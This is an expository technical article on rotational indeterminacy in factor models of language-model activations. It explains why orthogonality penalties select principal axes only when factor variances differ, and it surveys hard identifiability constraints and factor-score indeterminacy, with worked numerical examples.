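# Rotational indeterminacy in factor analysis of neural network activations, and what orthogonality penalties can fix

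## The factor model, its rotation problem and activations as data

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many measured variables using a smaller number of hidden variables, called factors. Psychologists developed it in the early twentieth century to explain scores on sets of mental tests, and researchers now use it in fields from genomics to marketing. In a fitted model, each factor has a set of loadings, which are numbers for how strongly it affects each measured variable. Analysts use the loadings to interpret and name the factors. However, many different sets of loadings fit the same data equally well, because rotating the axes of the factor space leaves the fit unchanged, a problem called rotational indeterminacy.

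The rotation problem also arises when the measured variables are a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, would like to split activations into directions that each stand for one thing, and factor analysis is a natural tool to try. Statisticians who model longitudinal data, repeated measurements of the same subjects over time, often fix the axes with an orthogonality penalty, a term in the fitting objective that grows as the columns of loadings depart from right angles. Whether the same penalty would help with a network depends first on what the plain factor model leaves undetermined.

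### Activations and the hope that directions carry meaning

A neural network computes a vector, called an activation, at every layer for each position in its input. In a language model, each position holds one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Most current language models are transformers, in which each position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. The residual stream after layer 20 is therefore the token's initial vector plus the outputs of the first 20 layers. In a large model, it has thousands of coordinates.

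There is little reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) points out that the stream has no preferred orientation before training. The layers read from it and write to it mainly through learned matrices, which could compensate for a rotation of the whole space. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions, which may lie at any angle to the coordinate axes.

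The expectation that such directions exist is called the linear representation hypothesis. In its best-known illustration, subtracting the word vector for "queen" from that for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if one direction stood for gender. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted five papers using the term by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. Some of the evidence is strong. A direction found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and raising the activation along it steers the model's text towards the bridge. Other concepts do not fit the hypothesis. For example, several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture.

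The survey also shows how much the results depend on the choice of concept. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read activations, on a network that had learned the board game Othello from records of play. Probes that classified stones as black or white reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours" reached 99 percent in a middle layer.

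The simplest formal version of the hypothesis, given in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), is that an activation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. This does not require the vectors to be orthogonal, or even unique. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) makes this point explicitly and gives superposition as a central reason. Under superposition, models represent many rarely active features in overlapping subspaces, so a direction estimated from a finite set of examples can pick up other features that happen to occur alongside the target.

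### The factor model

If each concept's vector has a strength that varies from input to input, the sum of vectors becomes a factor model without noise. Let x be one activation with d coordinates, after subtracting the average activation. With k factors, where k is smaller than d, the model is

x = Λz + ε, with z ~ N(0, I) and ε ~ N(0, Ψ).

Here z is the vector of k factor values for this input, and N(0, I) means the factors are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance one. The loading matrix Λ is d × k, and its j-th column, λⱼ, is the direction in which factor j moves the activation. The noise ε is independent of z, and its covariance matrix Ψ is diagonal, so the noise is independent across coordinates.

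Anderson and Rubin (1956), in *Statistical Inference in Factor Analysis*, set out this model for mental tests. Here x holds a person's test scores and z holds their mental factors. The noise combines measurement error with any ability specific to one test, because one set of scores per person is not enough to separate the two.

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) fits a mixture of factor models of the form above to residual-stream activations from two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The mixture has up to 32,000 regions of activation space, each with its own mean and its own ten factors, and was trained on 100 million activations.

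The covariance of x follows by substitution. Since x has mean zero, its covariance is the expected value of xxᵀ:

E[xxᵀ] = E[(Λz + ε)(Λz + ε)ᵀ] = Λ E[zzᵀ] Λᵀ + Λ E[zεᵀ] + E[εzᵀ] Λᵀ + E[εεᵀ].

The two middle terms vanish because z and ε are independent with mean zero. E[zzᵀ] is the identity and E[εεᵀ] is Ψ, which leaves

Cov(x) = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ.

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian group factor analysis with structured sparsity*, write the first term as a sum, λ₁λ₁ᵀ + … + λₖλₖᵀ, with one piece for each factor. Because Ψ is diagonal, it affects only the variances, so every covariance between two coordinates comes from the factors they share.

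### Why the axes can turn

Take any orthogonal matrix Q with k rows and columns, so that QQᵀ = I. Such a matrix turns or reflects the axes of the factor space and keeps lengths and angles. Replace Λ by ΛQ and z by Qᵀz. The product is the same as before, since ΛQQᵀz = Λz. The new factors are still independent Gaussians with variance one, because the covariance of Qᵀz is QᵀQ = I. And the covariance of the activations is

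(ΛQ)(ΛQ)ᵀ + Ψ = ΛQQᵀΛᵀ + Ψ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ.

A Gaussian distribution with mean zero is fully determined by its covariance, so the two versions of the model give every possible dataset the same probability, and more data cannot distinguish them. Shalizi (2016), in *Factor Models*, therefore asks of the factors, "how on Earth can we interpret them?"

Anderson and Rubin also proved the converse. Suppose LLᵀ = ΛΛᵀ, where L and Λ each have k linearly independent columns. Multiplying both sides on the right by L(LᵀL)⁻¹ gives L = ΛB with B = ΛᵀL(LᵀL)⁻¹, and substituting back gives BᵀB = I. So L is a rotation of Λ, and rotation is the only freedom left once ΛΛᵀ is known. The data can determine the subspace that the columns span and how much factor variance lies along each line inside it, but not which of those lines are the factors.

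A rotation of k axes has k(k − 1)/2 free angles, which is one for two factors and 45 for each of the ten-factor regions that Shafran and colleagues fitted. The count is larger if the factors may be correlated or have any variance, because Λ can then be multiplied by any invertible matrix. *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025) gives the minimum number of constraints as k². Requiring z to have covariance I supplies k(k + 1)/2 of these, leaving k(k − 1)/2, one for each angle of Q.

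The rotation Q is different from a rotation of activation space. Q multiplies Λ on the right, which mixes the factors and leaves x unchanged. A rotation R of activation space multiplies on the left, replacing x by Rx, Λ by RΛ and Ψ by RΨRᵀ, which is usually not diagonal. The factor model therefore does not determine the axes of the factor space, but its diagonal Ψ assumes that the noise is uncorrelated in the network's own coordinates. That assumption needs justification for a residual stream that starts training with no preferred coordinates.

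### An example with four tests

Suppose that students take four tests: vocabulary, reading, algebra and geometry. Two factors drive the scores. The first moves only vocabulary and reading, and the second moves only algebra and geometry. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees with the matrix Q whose rows are (1, −1)/√2 and (1, 1)/√2. The two loading matrices, rounded to two decimals, are:

| Test | Λ, factor 1 | Λ, factor 2 | ΛQ, factor 1 | ΛQ, factor 2 |
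|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.80 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Reading | 0.60 | 0 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| Algebra | 0 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Geometry | 0 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Let the noise variances be 0.36, 0.64, 0.36 and 0.64, so that every score has variance one. Both loading matrices then give this covariance:

| | Vocabulary | Reading | Algebra | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
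| Reading | 0.48 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Algebra | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Geometry | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 1 |

The covariance of vocabulary and reading is 0.48 with either Λ or ΛQ. With Λ, all of it comes from factor 1 (0.80 × 0.60), while with ΛQ each factor contributes 0.24. The covariance of vocabulary and algebra is zero with either matrix. The two tests share no factor in Λ, while in ΛQ the first factor contributes 0.32 and the second contributes −0.32.

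An analyst who saw Λ would name the factors "verbal ability" and "mathematical ability". An analyst who saw ΛQ would find one factor that raises all four scores and another that raises the mathematical scores while lowering the verbal ones, and would naturally name them "general ability" and "a leaning towards mathematics over language". These are different accounts of how students differ, and we could not choose between them by testing more students. An orthogonality penalty would not help either, because the two factors here are equally strong and so the columns are at right angles in both matrices.

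If the four variables were coordinates of an activation, the first analyst might report one direction for French text and another for legal text, while the second would report the sum and difference of those two directions.

The example holds Ψ fixed because, with four variables and two factors, the covariance matrix supplies too few equations to determine it. For instance, loadings of 0.96 and 0.50 on the first two tests would also give a covariance of 0.48, with different noise variances. Ψ has to be determined before the rotation can be resolved. *Efficiently resolving rotational ambiguity in Bayesian matrix sampling with matching* (2021) calls this step "often overlooked" and notes that a model with one factor needs at least three nonzero loadings. Anderson and Rubin give a sufficient condition for any number of factors k: after any one row of Λ is deleted, the remaining rows must contain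 two separate sets that each have rank k. This requires at least 2k + 1 variables. Activations with thousands of coordinates usually have enough variables for a modest number of factors, but adding coordinates does not resolve the rotation.

### Sign, order and scale

Some of the freedom in Λ is harmless. Multiplying a column and its factor by −1 changes only which end of the axis counts as positive, and swapping two columns changes only their numbering. *On the identifiability of Bayesian factor analytic models* (2020) describes both operations with signed permutation matrices, which have a single nonzero entry, 1 or −1, in each row and column. These matrices are special cases of Q, and there are 2ᵏ × k! of them for k factors. When k is two, there are eight, and all of them keep the axes on the same two lines. A general rotation can turn those lines by any angle, however small.

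The sign and order of factors still need care in computation. Some methods draw many samples of the loading matrix, and these can differ by sign flips and changes in factor order. Liang, Hansen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Multi-Study Factor Analysis* that averaging the samples without first aligning them gives misleading results. Shafran and colleagues handle sign by labelling the two ends of each loading separately.

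Scale is a separate issue from Q. Doubling a column of Λ and halving its factor leaves the product Λz unchanged. Requiring each factor to have variance one rules this out, and even without that requirement the column would stay on the same line. The usual standard is therefore uniqueness only up to order and sign.

### Thurstone's simple structure

In 1935 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed choosing, among all the rotations that fit equally well, the one whose loading matrix has as many zeros as possible, so that each test depends on few factors. He called this pattern simple structure and in 1947 listed five rules for recognising it. *Algebraic Approach for Orthomax Rotations* (Fukasaku, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025) restates them in modern notation. The first rule requires at least one zero in every row, and the fifth requires that, for every pair of columns, few rows have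 nonzero entries in both. Thurstone rotated the axes by hand and judged the plots by eye. Varimax and other computer methods later automated the search.

In the four-test example, the rules select Λ, which has a zero in every row, over ΛQ, which has no zeros. Λ also meets the stricter standard of perfect simple structure, in which each row has at most one nonzero entry. If a rotation achieves perfect simple structure and every factor has a nonzero loading, that rotation is unique up to the order and signs of the factors.

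Statisticians objected, and *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) quotes Thurstone's surprise at the "storm of protest". The objection is sound under the Gaussian model. Λ and ΛQ have the same likelihood, so the preference for zeros comes from the analyst. It becomes a claim about the world only with a further assumption, for instance that most factors have no effect on most variables.

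### Gaussian processes and sparse autoencoders

Thurstone added an assumption about Λ. It is also possible to add one about z, and two quite different models do so.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. A mean for every point and a covariance for every pair of points determine the distribution. A common choice sets the covariance between times s and t to exp(−(s − t)²/2ℓ²), so that values close together in time are similar and values much further apart than ℓ are nearly independent. Longitudinal factor models can use a Gaussian process to describe how a subject's factor values change between visits, whereas the plain model would draw a new, independent z each time. In a language model, a token's position in the text would have to replace time.

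A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to reconstruct each activation x from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns x into a list of coefficients, one per direction, most of them zero. A decoder multiplies each direction by its coefficient and adds the results to approximate x. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error and keeps the coefficients sparse, either by penalising their size or by retaining only the largest few. The dictionary usually has more directions than x has coordinates, whereas a factor model has fewer factors than variables. An SAE also has no exact counterpart to the freedom to choose Q in a factor model, because rotating the coefficients would generally make many of them nonzero.

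### Identifiable and interpretable directions

A direction can be identifiable without being interpretable, and vice versa. It is identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions determine it, up to order and sign. It is interpretable when a person can state what it means and that statement holds on new inputs and under intervention, which means that changing the activation along the direction should change the network's behaviour as the stated meaning predicts.

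Principal component analysis can determine a direction uniquely even when a few outliers dominate it. The method describes data by the orthogonal directions of greatest variance, second greatest variance and so on, and each direction is unique up to sign as long as those variances differ. Rohe and Zeng computed the 50 leading components of 300,000 New York Times articles, using the words in each article as data. A few outlying articles dominated twelve of the components, and Rohe and Zeng removed those twelve before going on, although they were as uniquely determined as the other 38.

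The four tests illustrate the reverse case. "Verbal ability" and "general ability" are both sensible descriptions of a student, and each would correctly predict the scores if one could raise it directly, but the data don't favor either one. Something similar happened with the language models that Shafran and colleagues studied. They collected the texts with the highest and lowest values on individual loadings. After checking GPT-5-mini's labels against those of graduate students, they had it label what the texts had in common. Both the model and the students could answer "no pattern", but they rarely did. However, as Shafran and colleagues note, the likelihood used to fit those loadings is the same for every rotation within a region, and training began from random values. Training from a different start could have ended on other axes, and the labellers might well have found patterns in those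 too.

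## What an orthogonality penalty determines and what it leaves open

Unlike the likelihood, an orthogonality penalty changes when the factor axes turn. For a loading matrix Λ with columns λ₁, …, λₖ, the penalty is

P(Λ) = Σ (λⱼᵀλₗ)², summed over all pairs j < l.

P is zero when every pair of columns is at right angles, and positive otherwise. An analyst minimises the misfit, for instance the negative log-likelihood, plus wP, where w is a positive weight. In the plain factor model, this picks out the principal axes of the factor subspace, which are the orthogonal directions of greatest factor variance, second greatest and so on. Where some of these variances are equal, the penalty does not determine the corresponding axes. The principal axes also need not be the directions that a network uses.

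### Why the penalty selects the principal axes

The singular value decomposition writes any d × k matrix as Λ = USVᵀ. Here U is a d × k matrix whose columns u₁, …, uₖ have length one and are at right angles to each other, S is a diagonal matrix with entries s₁ ≥ … ≥ sₖ ≥ 0, and V is a k × k orthogonal matrix. V is therefore one of the rotations Q that leave the fit unchanged. Setting Q = V gives

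ΛV = USVᵀV = US.

Column j of US is sⱼuⱼ. These columns are orthogonal, so P(ΛV) = 0. ΛV also fits the data exactly as well as Λ.

The size of the weight w therefore has no effect on the optimum. Let F be the misfit and F\* its lowest possible value. The penalty P is never negative, so F + wP cannot fall below F\*, and the rotated matrix ΛV of a best fit reaches F\*. So every minimiser of F + wP has the lowest possible misfit and orthogonal columns, whether w is 0.001 or 1,000.

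Multiplying out the covariance identifies these columns:

ΛΛᵀ = US²Uᵀ = s₁²u₁u₁ᵀ + … + sₖ²uₖuₖᵀ.

The uⱼ are the eigenvectors of ΛΛᵀ, and the squared length of column j, sⱼ², is the factor variance along uⱼ. A further rotation Q keeps the columns orthogonal only if QᵀS²Q is diagonal. When the squared lengths all differ, such a Q can only reorder the columns and flip their signs.

An analyst could get the same answer without a penalty by fitting Λ from any starting point, computing its singular value decomposition and reporting US. The principal components of the activations generally have different directions, because they are the eigenvectors of ΛΛᵀ + Ψ. The k leading components match the principal axes of the factor subspace when the noise variance is the same in every coordinate.

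The argument depends on the misfit being the same for every rotation, which requires three things of the model:

- The factors must be isotropic, meaning independent with equal variance and no other difference in distribution. If one factor changed slowly over time and another quickly, a rotation would mix them and change the likelihood.
- The columns must be free to take any length.
- No other term in the objective may depend on the rotation. A penalty on the sum of squared loadings is harmless, since rotation leaves that sum unchanged. A penalty on the sum of absolute loadings is not: for the four tests, that sum is 2.80 with Λ and 3.96 with ΛQ.

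When one of these conditions fails, the optimum can be a compromise between the penalty and the rest of the objective, and it then depends on the penalty weight.

### The case of two factors

Let λ₁ and λ₂ be orthogonal columns with squared lengths a and b. Turning the factor axes by an angle θ gives the new columns

λ₁′ = cos θ · λ₁ + sin θ · λ₂ and λ₂′ = −sin θ · λ₁ + cos θ · λ₂.

Since λ₁ᵀλ₂ = 0, their inner product is (b − a) sin θ cos θ, which equals −(a − b) sin(2θ)/2. Squaring it gives

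P(θ) = (a − b)² sin²(2θ)/4.

With a = 4 and b = 1, the penalty is 0.56 at 15 degrees, 1.69 at 30 degrees and 2.25 at 45 degrees, and returns to zero at 90 degrees, where the columns have swapped places. The rotation can make the columns non-orthogonal because Q rotates the factor axes, and columns of unequal length do not turn rigidly with them. At 45 degrees both columns have squared length 2.5, and the lines they lie on meet at 53 degrees.

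If a = b, the penalty is zero at every angle, as with the four tests, where both columns have squared length 0.80² + 0.60² = 1. A very small change would break the tie. If the vocabulary loading were 0.81 instead of 0.80, the penalty would select Λ, and the analyst would report verbal and mathematical ability. If the first column of ΛQ were one per cent longer instead, the penalty would select ΛQ, and the analyst would report general ability and a leaning towards mathematics. The selection depends only on differences in variance between directions, which have no obvious connection to which description of the students is better.

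The penalty can also select directions that did not generate the data. Suppose a network represents French text along the direction (2, 0) and legal text along (0.5, 0.87), in the plane containing both, and the two factors are independent. The directions are 60 degrees apart and their inner product is 1, so P = 1. An equally good fit with P = 0 exists, with axes at 7 and 97 degrees from the French direction. The first axis is close to the French direction, but the second is 37 degrees from the legal direction, and moving an activation along it would also change the French factor. More data would locate the second axis more precisely but would not bring it closer to the legal direction. We should expect errors of this kind under superposition, where features outnumber dimensions and cannot all be at right angles.

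### How firmly the penalty holds the axes

In a Bayesian analysis, the penalty becomes a prior on Λ with density proportional to exp(−P/2ν), where a smaller ν means a stronger penalty. *Bayesian modeling of nearly mutually orthogonal processes* (Matuk, Herring and Dunson, 2022) uses a prior of this form, with ν = 0.0001, in a longitudinal model whose loadings are curves over time.

For small angles, sin(2θ) is close to 2θ, so P is close to (a − b)²θ². The prior density of the angle is then roughly exp(−(a − b)²θ²/2ν), a Gaussian with standard deviation

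√ν / |a − b|.

The likelihood is flat in θ. Once the data have fixed ΛΛᵀ, this prior is therefore also the posterior, provided that the rest of the prior does not depend on the rotation. With ν = 0.0001 it gives:

| Gap a − b | Spread of the angle (radians) | Spread (degrees) | Density at 45° relative to 0° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0033 | 0.19 | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.7 | 0.000004 |
| 0.03 | 0.33 | 19 | 0.32 |
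| 0.01 | about 1 | about 57 | 0.88 |

The small-angle formula fails in the last row, because one radian is more than the 45 degrees between the best and worst angles. But the exact density also shows that the prior gives almost no information about the axes, since the worst angle is 88 percent as probable as the best.

These figures depend on the units of the data. Multiplying every activation by 10 multiplies the squared lengths and their gap by 100, and divides the spread of the angle by 100. Keeping the spread the same would require a ν 10,000 times larger. A value of ν that worked for one dataset is therefore little help in choosing ν for a residual stream, whose scale can differ between models and layers.

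Gradient descent has the same problem, even though any positive weight w is enough at the optimum. The curvature of wP around the best angle is 2w(a − b)², which is 90,000 times smaller when the gap a − b is 0.01 than when it is 3. Training can therefore reach a nearly perfect fit long before the axes reach the best angle.

Linear autoencoders are a practical example. These networks compress x to k numbers with one matrix, the encoder, and reconstruct it with another, the decoder. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, 2019) explains that they learn the principal subspace but not the axes, because putting any invertible matrix and its inverse between encoder and decoder leaves the output unchanged. Penalising all squared weights equally reduces this freedom to rotations. The principal axes are then the left singular vectors of the decoder, which correspond to the columns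 of U above.

*Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (Bao, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) instead gives each of the k compressed dimensions its own penalty weight, so a dimension with a heavier penalty has to take a direction of lower variance. The paper proves that the ordered principal axes are the only minimum, up to sign. However, gradient descent found the subspace quickly and the rotation very slowly, as it followed a narrow curved valley in the loss. The delay grew with the number of dimensions and was nearly invisible in the training and validation losses. This penalty differs from P but also separates the axes only through differences in variance. The paper notes that a singular value decomposition in the small compressed space finds the axes directly. It also introduces an update rule with an explicit rotation term, which converged much faster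 than the penalties.

### Close variances and limited data

So far ΛΛᵀ has been known exactly. With a finite sample, the principal axes of the estimate differ from the true ones, and the error again depends on the gap. Take two true axes with factor variances a and b, and suppose that the estimate of ΛΛᵀ contains a spurious covariance e between them. The estimated axes are then off by an angle φ, where

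tan(2φ) = 2e/(a − b).

An error of e = 0.01 rotates the axes by 0.19 degrees when the gap a − b is 3, and by 32 degrees when the gap is 0.01. When the rotation angle φ is small, it is about e/(a − b), which has the same form as the spread √ν/|a − b| that the penalty allows.

*A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014) gives a bound that holds for any covariance matrix. The sine of the angle between an estimated eigenvector and the true one is at most 2E/g, where E is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the error in the covariance matrix and g is the distance from the true eigenvalue to the nearest other eigenvalue. With E = 0.1 and g = 3, the angle is at most about 4 degrees. With the same E and g = 0.01, the bound is 20, which does not restrict the angle because a sine cannot exceed 1.

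Strengthening the penalty does not reduce this sampling error. With ν = 0.00000001, the prior holds the angle to about 0.01 radians around the principal axis of the fitted ΛΛᵀ, even at a gap of 0.01, but that axis may still be 32 degrees from the true one. An analyst who reports only the best fit would see a sharply defined direction. A full posterior would show the uncertainty in that direction because it also varies ΛΛᵀ.

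Szwagier and Pennec (2023), in *The curse of isotropy*, drew 25 datasets from a two-dimensional Gaussian with equal variance in all directions and computed the principal components of each. The components were spread evenly across all directions. A larger sample does not help when the true variances are exactly equal, because there is no true axis to converge to. Software still returns a definite set of axes, because the variances estimated from real data are never exactly equal.

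One test of whether a gap is too small to trust compares a Gaussian model in which two neighbouring eigenvalues are equal with one in which they differ, using the Bayesian information criterion, which weighs fit against the number of parameters. With 1,000 samples, the model with equal eigenvalues scores better whenever the relative gap, (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)/ℓ₁, is below 21 percent. The criterion is known to favour simple models, but the alternatives tested also gave thresholds of roughly 10 to 20 percent. All but one of a collection of classical datasets had at least one pair of neighbouring eigenvalues below the threshold, and some of these pairs were among the largest eigenvalues, which researchers usually interpret.

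Interpretability researchers have far more data than this. By the same formula, the threshold is about 1 percent for a million samples and 0.12 percent for 100 million, the number of activations that Shafran and colleagues used. Both figures assume independent samples, which activations from neighbouring tokens are unlikely to be. Adding factors within a fixed range of variances narrows the gaps between the variances. Ten variances that fall from 4 to 1 in equal ratios have relative gaps of 14 percent, while a hundred over the same range have gaps of 1.4 percent.

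### Directions of fixed length

Many methods scale each direction to length one and represent its strength in the coefficients. Whether the penalty still determines the axes then depends on what the model assumes about the coefficients.

The loading matrix Λ can be written as WD, where the columns of W have length one and the diagonal matrix D holds the original column lengths. If the factors remain independent with variance one and D is free, this only changes the notation. The covariance is WD²Wᵀ + Ψ, and if the columns of W are orthogonal, they must again be the principal axes.

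The axes are lost when the coefficients may vary together in any way. Suppose that a model approximates x by Wc, where c can be any vector of coefficients. For every rotation Q, the directions WQ with coefficients Qᵀc give the same approximation. If the columns of W are orthonormal, meaning that they have length one and are at right angles, then so are those of WQ, since

(WQ)ᵀ(WQ) = QᵀWᵀWQ = QᵀQ = I.

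Every orthonormal basis of the subspace therefore has zero penalty and the same reconstruction error. In the two-factor formula, setting a = b = 1 makes P zero at every angle. A factor model with correlated factors has the same problem, because a change in the factors' covariance matrix can compensate for the rotation. Requiring the coefficients to be uncorrelated would restore the principal axes, again provided that their variances differ.

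The outcome can be worse if the factors must have variance one and the columns must also have equal lengths. In the example with a = 4 and b = 1, the two columns have equal lengths only after a rotation of 45 degrees in either direction, so only those rotations fit exactly. The penalty is also highest at those angles, so it conflicts with the fit, and the solution depends on the penalty's weight.

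The decoder directions of a sparse autoencoder usually have length one. They cannot all be orthogonal if the dictionary has more directions than the activation space has dimensions, which is common.

### Hard constraints

Statisticians often impose exact conditions on Λ instead of a penalty. The usual ones differ in what they require and in what the resulting axes depend on:

| Constraint | Determines the axes when | The axes depend on |
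|---|---|---|
| ΛᵀΛ is diagonal | its diagonal entries all differ | differences in factor variance |
| ΛᵀΨ⁻¹Λ is diagonal | its diagonal entries all differ | differences in factor variance relative to the noise |
| The first k rows of Λ have zeros above the diagonal | those k rows are linearly independent | which variables come first |
| k(k − 1)/2 loadings at chosen places are zero | a rank condition holds | which loadings the analyst sets to zero |

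As its weight grows, the orthogonality penalty approaches the constraint that ΛᵀΛ is diagonal, which gives the same axes as the penalty. *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* describes this constraint as widely studied but hard to interpret, since scientists rarely have grounds to believe that the columns of Λ are orthogonal. However, the constraint gives a tighter bound on the average squared error of the estimated factors than fixing the axes with zeros in Λ. With N samples and d variables, the paper's bound is of order 1/d + 1/N² under the constraint and 1/d + 1/N with zeros, apart from a slowly growing term in the latter. This is probably because, with zeros, a few estimated loadings set the whole rotation, so their errors affect every factor.

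The version with Ψ⁻¹ is common in maximum likelihood factor analysis. It gives less weight to variables with more noise. When all the noise variances are equal, it is equivalent to requiring ΛᵀΛ to be diagonal.

The most popular choice in econometrics and machine learning is a triangular pattern of zeros, in which the first variable loads only on factor 1, the second only on factors 1 and 2, and so on. Analysts usually require the diagonal loadings to be positive, which fixes the signs. Row 1 of Λ is (λ₁₁, 0, …, 0), so the first column of ΛΛᵀ equals λ₁₁ times the first column of Λ. Factor 1 is therefore the part of variable 1 that it shares with the other variables, and putting a different variable first would change factor 1. In a residual stream, factor 1 would be the shared part of an arbitrary coordinate.

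The form can also exclude the true loadings. *When it counts* (Frühwirth-Schnatter, Hosszejni and Lopes, 2023) gives an example with six variables, and the same problem arises with the four tests. If they are ordered vocabulary, reading, algebra, geometry, the first two rows of Λ are (0.80, 0) and (0.60, 0). Any rotation that keeps the zero in the first row also keeps the zero in the second, so the second diagonal loading cannot be positive. Moving algebra into second place solves the problem, but an analyst would have to know in advance that vocabulary and reading load only on the same factor.

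Their remedy is a generalised triangular form, in which the first nonzero loading of each column, its pivot, may be in any row as long as the pivots move down from one column to the next. They prove that every loading matrix has exactly one rotation into this form once ΛΛᵀ is known. For the four tests, the pivots are vocabulary and algebra. *The generalized lower triangular process prior* (Canale and Frühwirth-Schnatter, 2026) turns the form into a prior that places the pivots at random. An analyst can then set the expected number of factors separately from the expected share of zeros below the pivots. The order of the variables still matters. If all the loadings are nonzero before rotation, as they probably are in a residual stream, the pivots will almost always fall in the first k rows, making the generalised form the same as the ordinary one.

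Zeros in other positions can also work, but having the right number of them is not enough. *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* gives two counterexamples with three factors and three zeros. In one, factors 2 and 3 have their only zeros in the same row, so they can be rotated freely in their plane. In the other, each factor has a zero in a different row. A second loading matrix has the same zeros and the same ΛΛᵀ but is not a reordering or sign change of the first.

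The paper's theorem gives the exact condition for k(k − 1)/2 zeros. It must be possible to order the factors so that column r has r − 1 prescribed zeros, and the rows containing those zeros must have rank r − 1 when restricted to their first r entries. A zero loading means that the factor's axis is perpendicular to that row of Λ, viewed as a vector in the k-dimensional factor space. The argument starts with factor k, which must be perpendicular to k − 1 independent rows, leaving one possible line for its axis. Factor k − 1 must be perpendicular to that line and to k − 2 further rows, which again leaves one line, and so on down to factor 1.

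Correlated factors need twice as many zeros, with k − 1 in every column, and must meet a similar rank condition. Ten factors need 90 zeros instead of 45. A column that meets the condition has a determined direction even if the other columns do not meet it, which could help a researcher who cares about only one factor.

Psychologists can justify such zeros by writing test questions that should not involve a given trait, but nobody designs the coordinates of a residual stream this way. *Efficiently resolving rotational ambiguity in Bayesian matrix sampling with matching* warns that incorrect zeros can also restrict which covariance matrices the model can represent. It cites work in which fixing different loadings at zero led to failed convergence or to solutions that were no longer rotations of each other. Its method leaves Λ unconstrained during sampling and rotates each sample afterwards.

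### Factor scores remain uncertain after the rotation is fixed

Knowing Λ and Ψ exactly does not determine the factor values z for a particular input, because x = Λz + ε gives d equations in d + k unknowns, the entries of z and ε. Psychologists have known about this problem, called factor score indeterminacy, since the 1920s. Charles Spearman had proposed a single factor of general intelligence, and Wilson, reviewing Spearman's 1927 book, pointed out that many different variables could serve as that factor.

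Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, shows how to construct them. The best linear prediction of z from x is

ẑ = (I + ΛᵀΨ⁻¹Λ)⁻¹ ΛᵀΨ⁻¹x,

and the covariance of what it misses is C = (I + ΛᵀΨ⁻¹Λ)⁻¹. For factor j, the share of variance that the data predict is ρ² = 1 − Cⱼⱼ. Now draw a vector s of independent Gaussian noise that has nothing to do with x, and form

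z′ = ẑ + C^½ s and z″ = ẑ − C^½ s.

Both have covariance I, and in both cases the remainder, x − Λz′ or x − Λz″, is independent of the factors and has covariance Ψ. Each version therefore satisfies every assumption of the model. For each factor, the two versions share the predicted part, with variance ρ², and have opposite unpredicted parts, with variance 1 − ρ². Their correlation is

ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1,

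which is the lowest possible correlation between two valid versions. If the data predict half of a factor's variance, two equally valid versions of it can be completely uncorrelated.

For a single factor with a loading of 0.5 on each of p variables and noise variance 0.75, ΛᵀΨ⁻¹Λ = p × 0.25/0.75 = p/3, so ρ² = p/(p + 3).

| Variables | ρ² | Minimum correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
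| 100 | 0.971 | 0.94 |
| 2,304 | 0.9987 | 0.997 |

The last row has as many variables as Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has coordinates. Peeters proves that the indeterminacy vanishes as the number of variables grows. He therefore argues that factor analysis suits very high-dimensional data better than the short questionnaires psychologists use it for. The proof assumes that each factor affects a fixed share of the variables and that its nonzero loadings do not shrink towards zero relative to the noise.

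Some statisticians do not consider the indeterminacy a problem. Bartholomew argued that it is ordinary uncertainty about an unobserved quantity, which a posterior distribution for z fully describes. Peeters agrees that analysts should report this uncertainty but objects that doing so does not make the factor unique. For interpretability, the size of the uncertainty matters most in practice, and both sides would measure it with C.

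A factor's scores can be poorly determined even in a wide residual stream. When the columns are orthogonal and every coordinate has noise variance ψ, a factor with squared column length a has ρ² = a/(a + ψ), regardless of the number of coordinates. In the table's last row, the squared length is 2,304 × 0.25 = 576 and the noise variance is 0.75, so ρ² is about 0.999. A weak direction with squared length 0.75 in the same residual stream would have ρ² = 0.5, and two valid versions of its factor could be uncorrelated. The direction could still be well determined, and a researcher could still test it by moving activations along it. But a label based on the texts with the highest predicted scores would describe ẑ, which in this case captures only half of the factor's variance.

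## The longitudinal model that uses the penalty

Matuk and colleagues built the orthogonality penalty into a model of repeated measurements and used it to study how young children gain weight. They call the resulting prior a nearly mutually orthogonal process. They released the paper in 2022 and most recently revised it in 2026. Besides the penalty, differences in smoothness between the loadings can also fix the axes in their model.

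Let xᵢ(t) be the weight of child i at age t. The model is

xᵢ(t) = μ(t) + λ₁(t)·zᵢ₁ + … + λₖ(t)·zᵢₖ + εᵢ(t).

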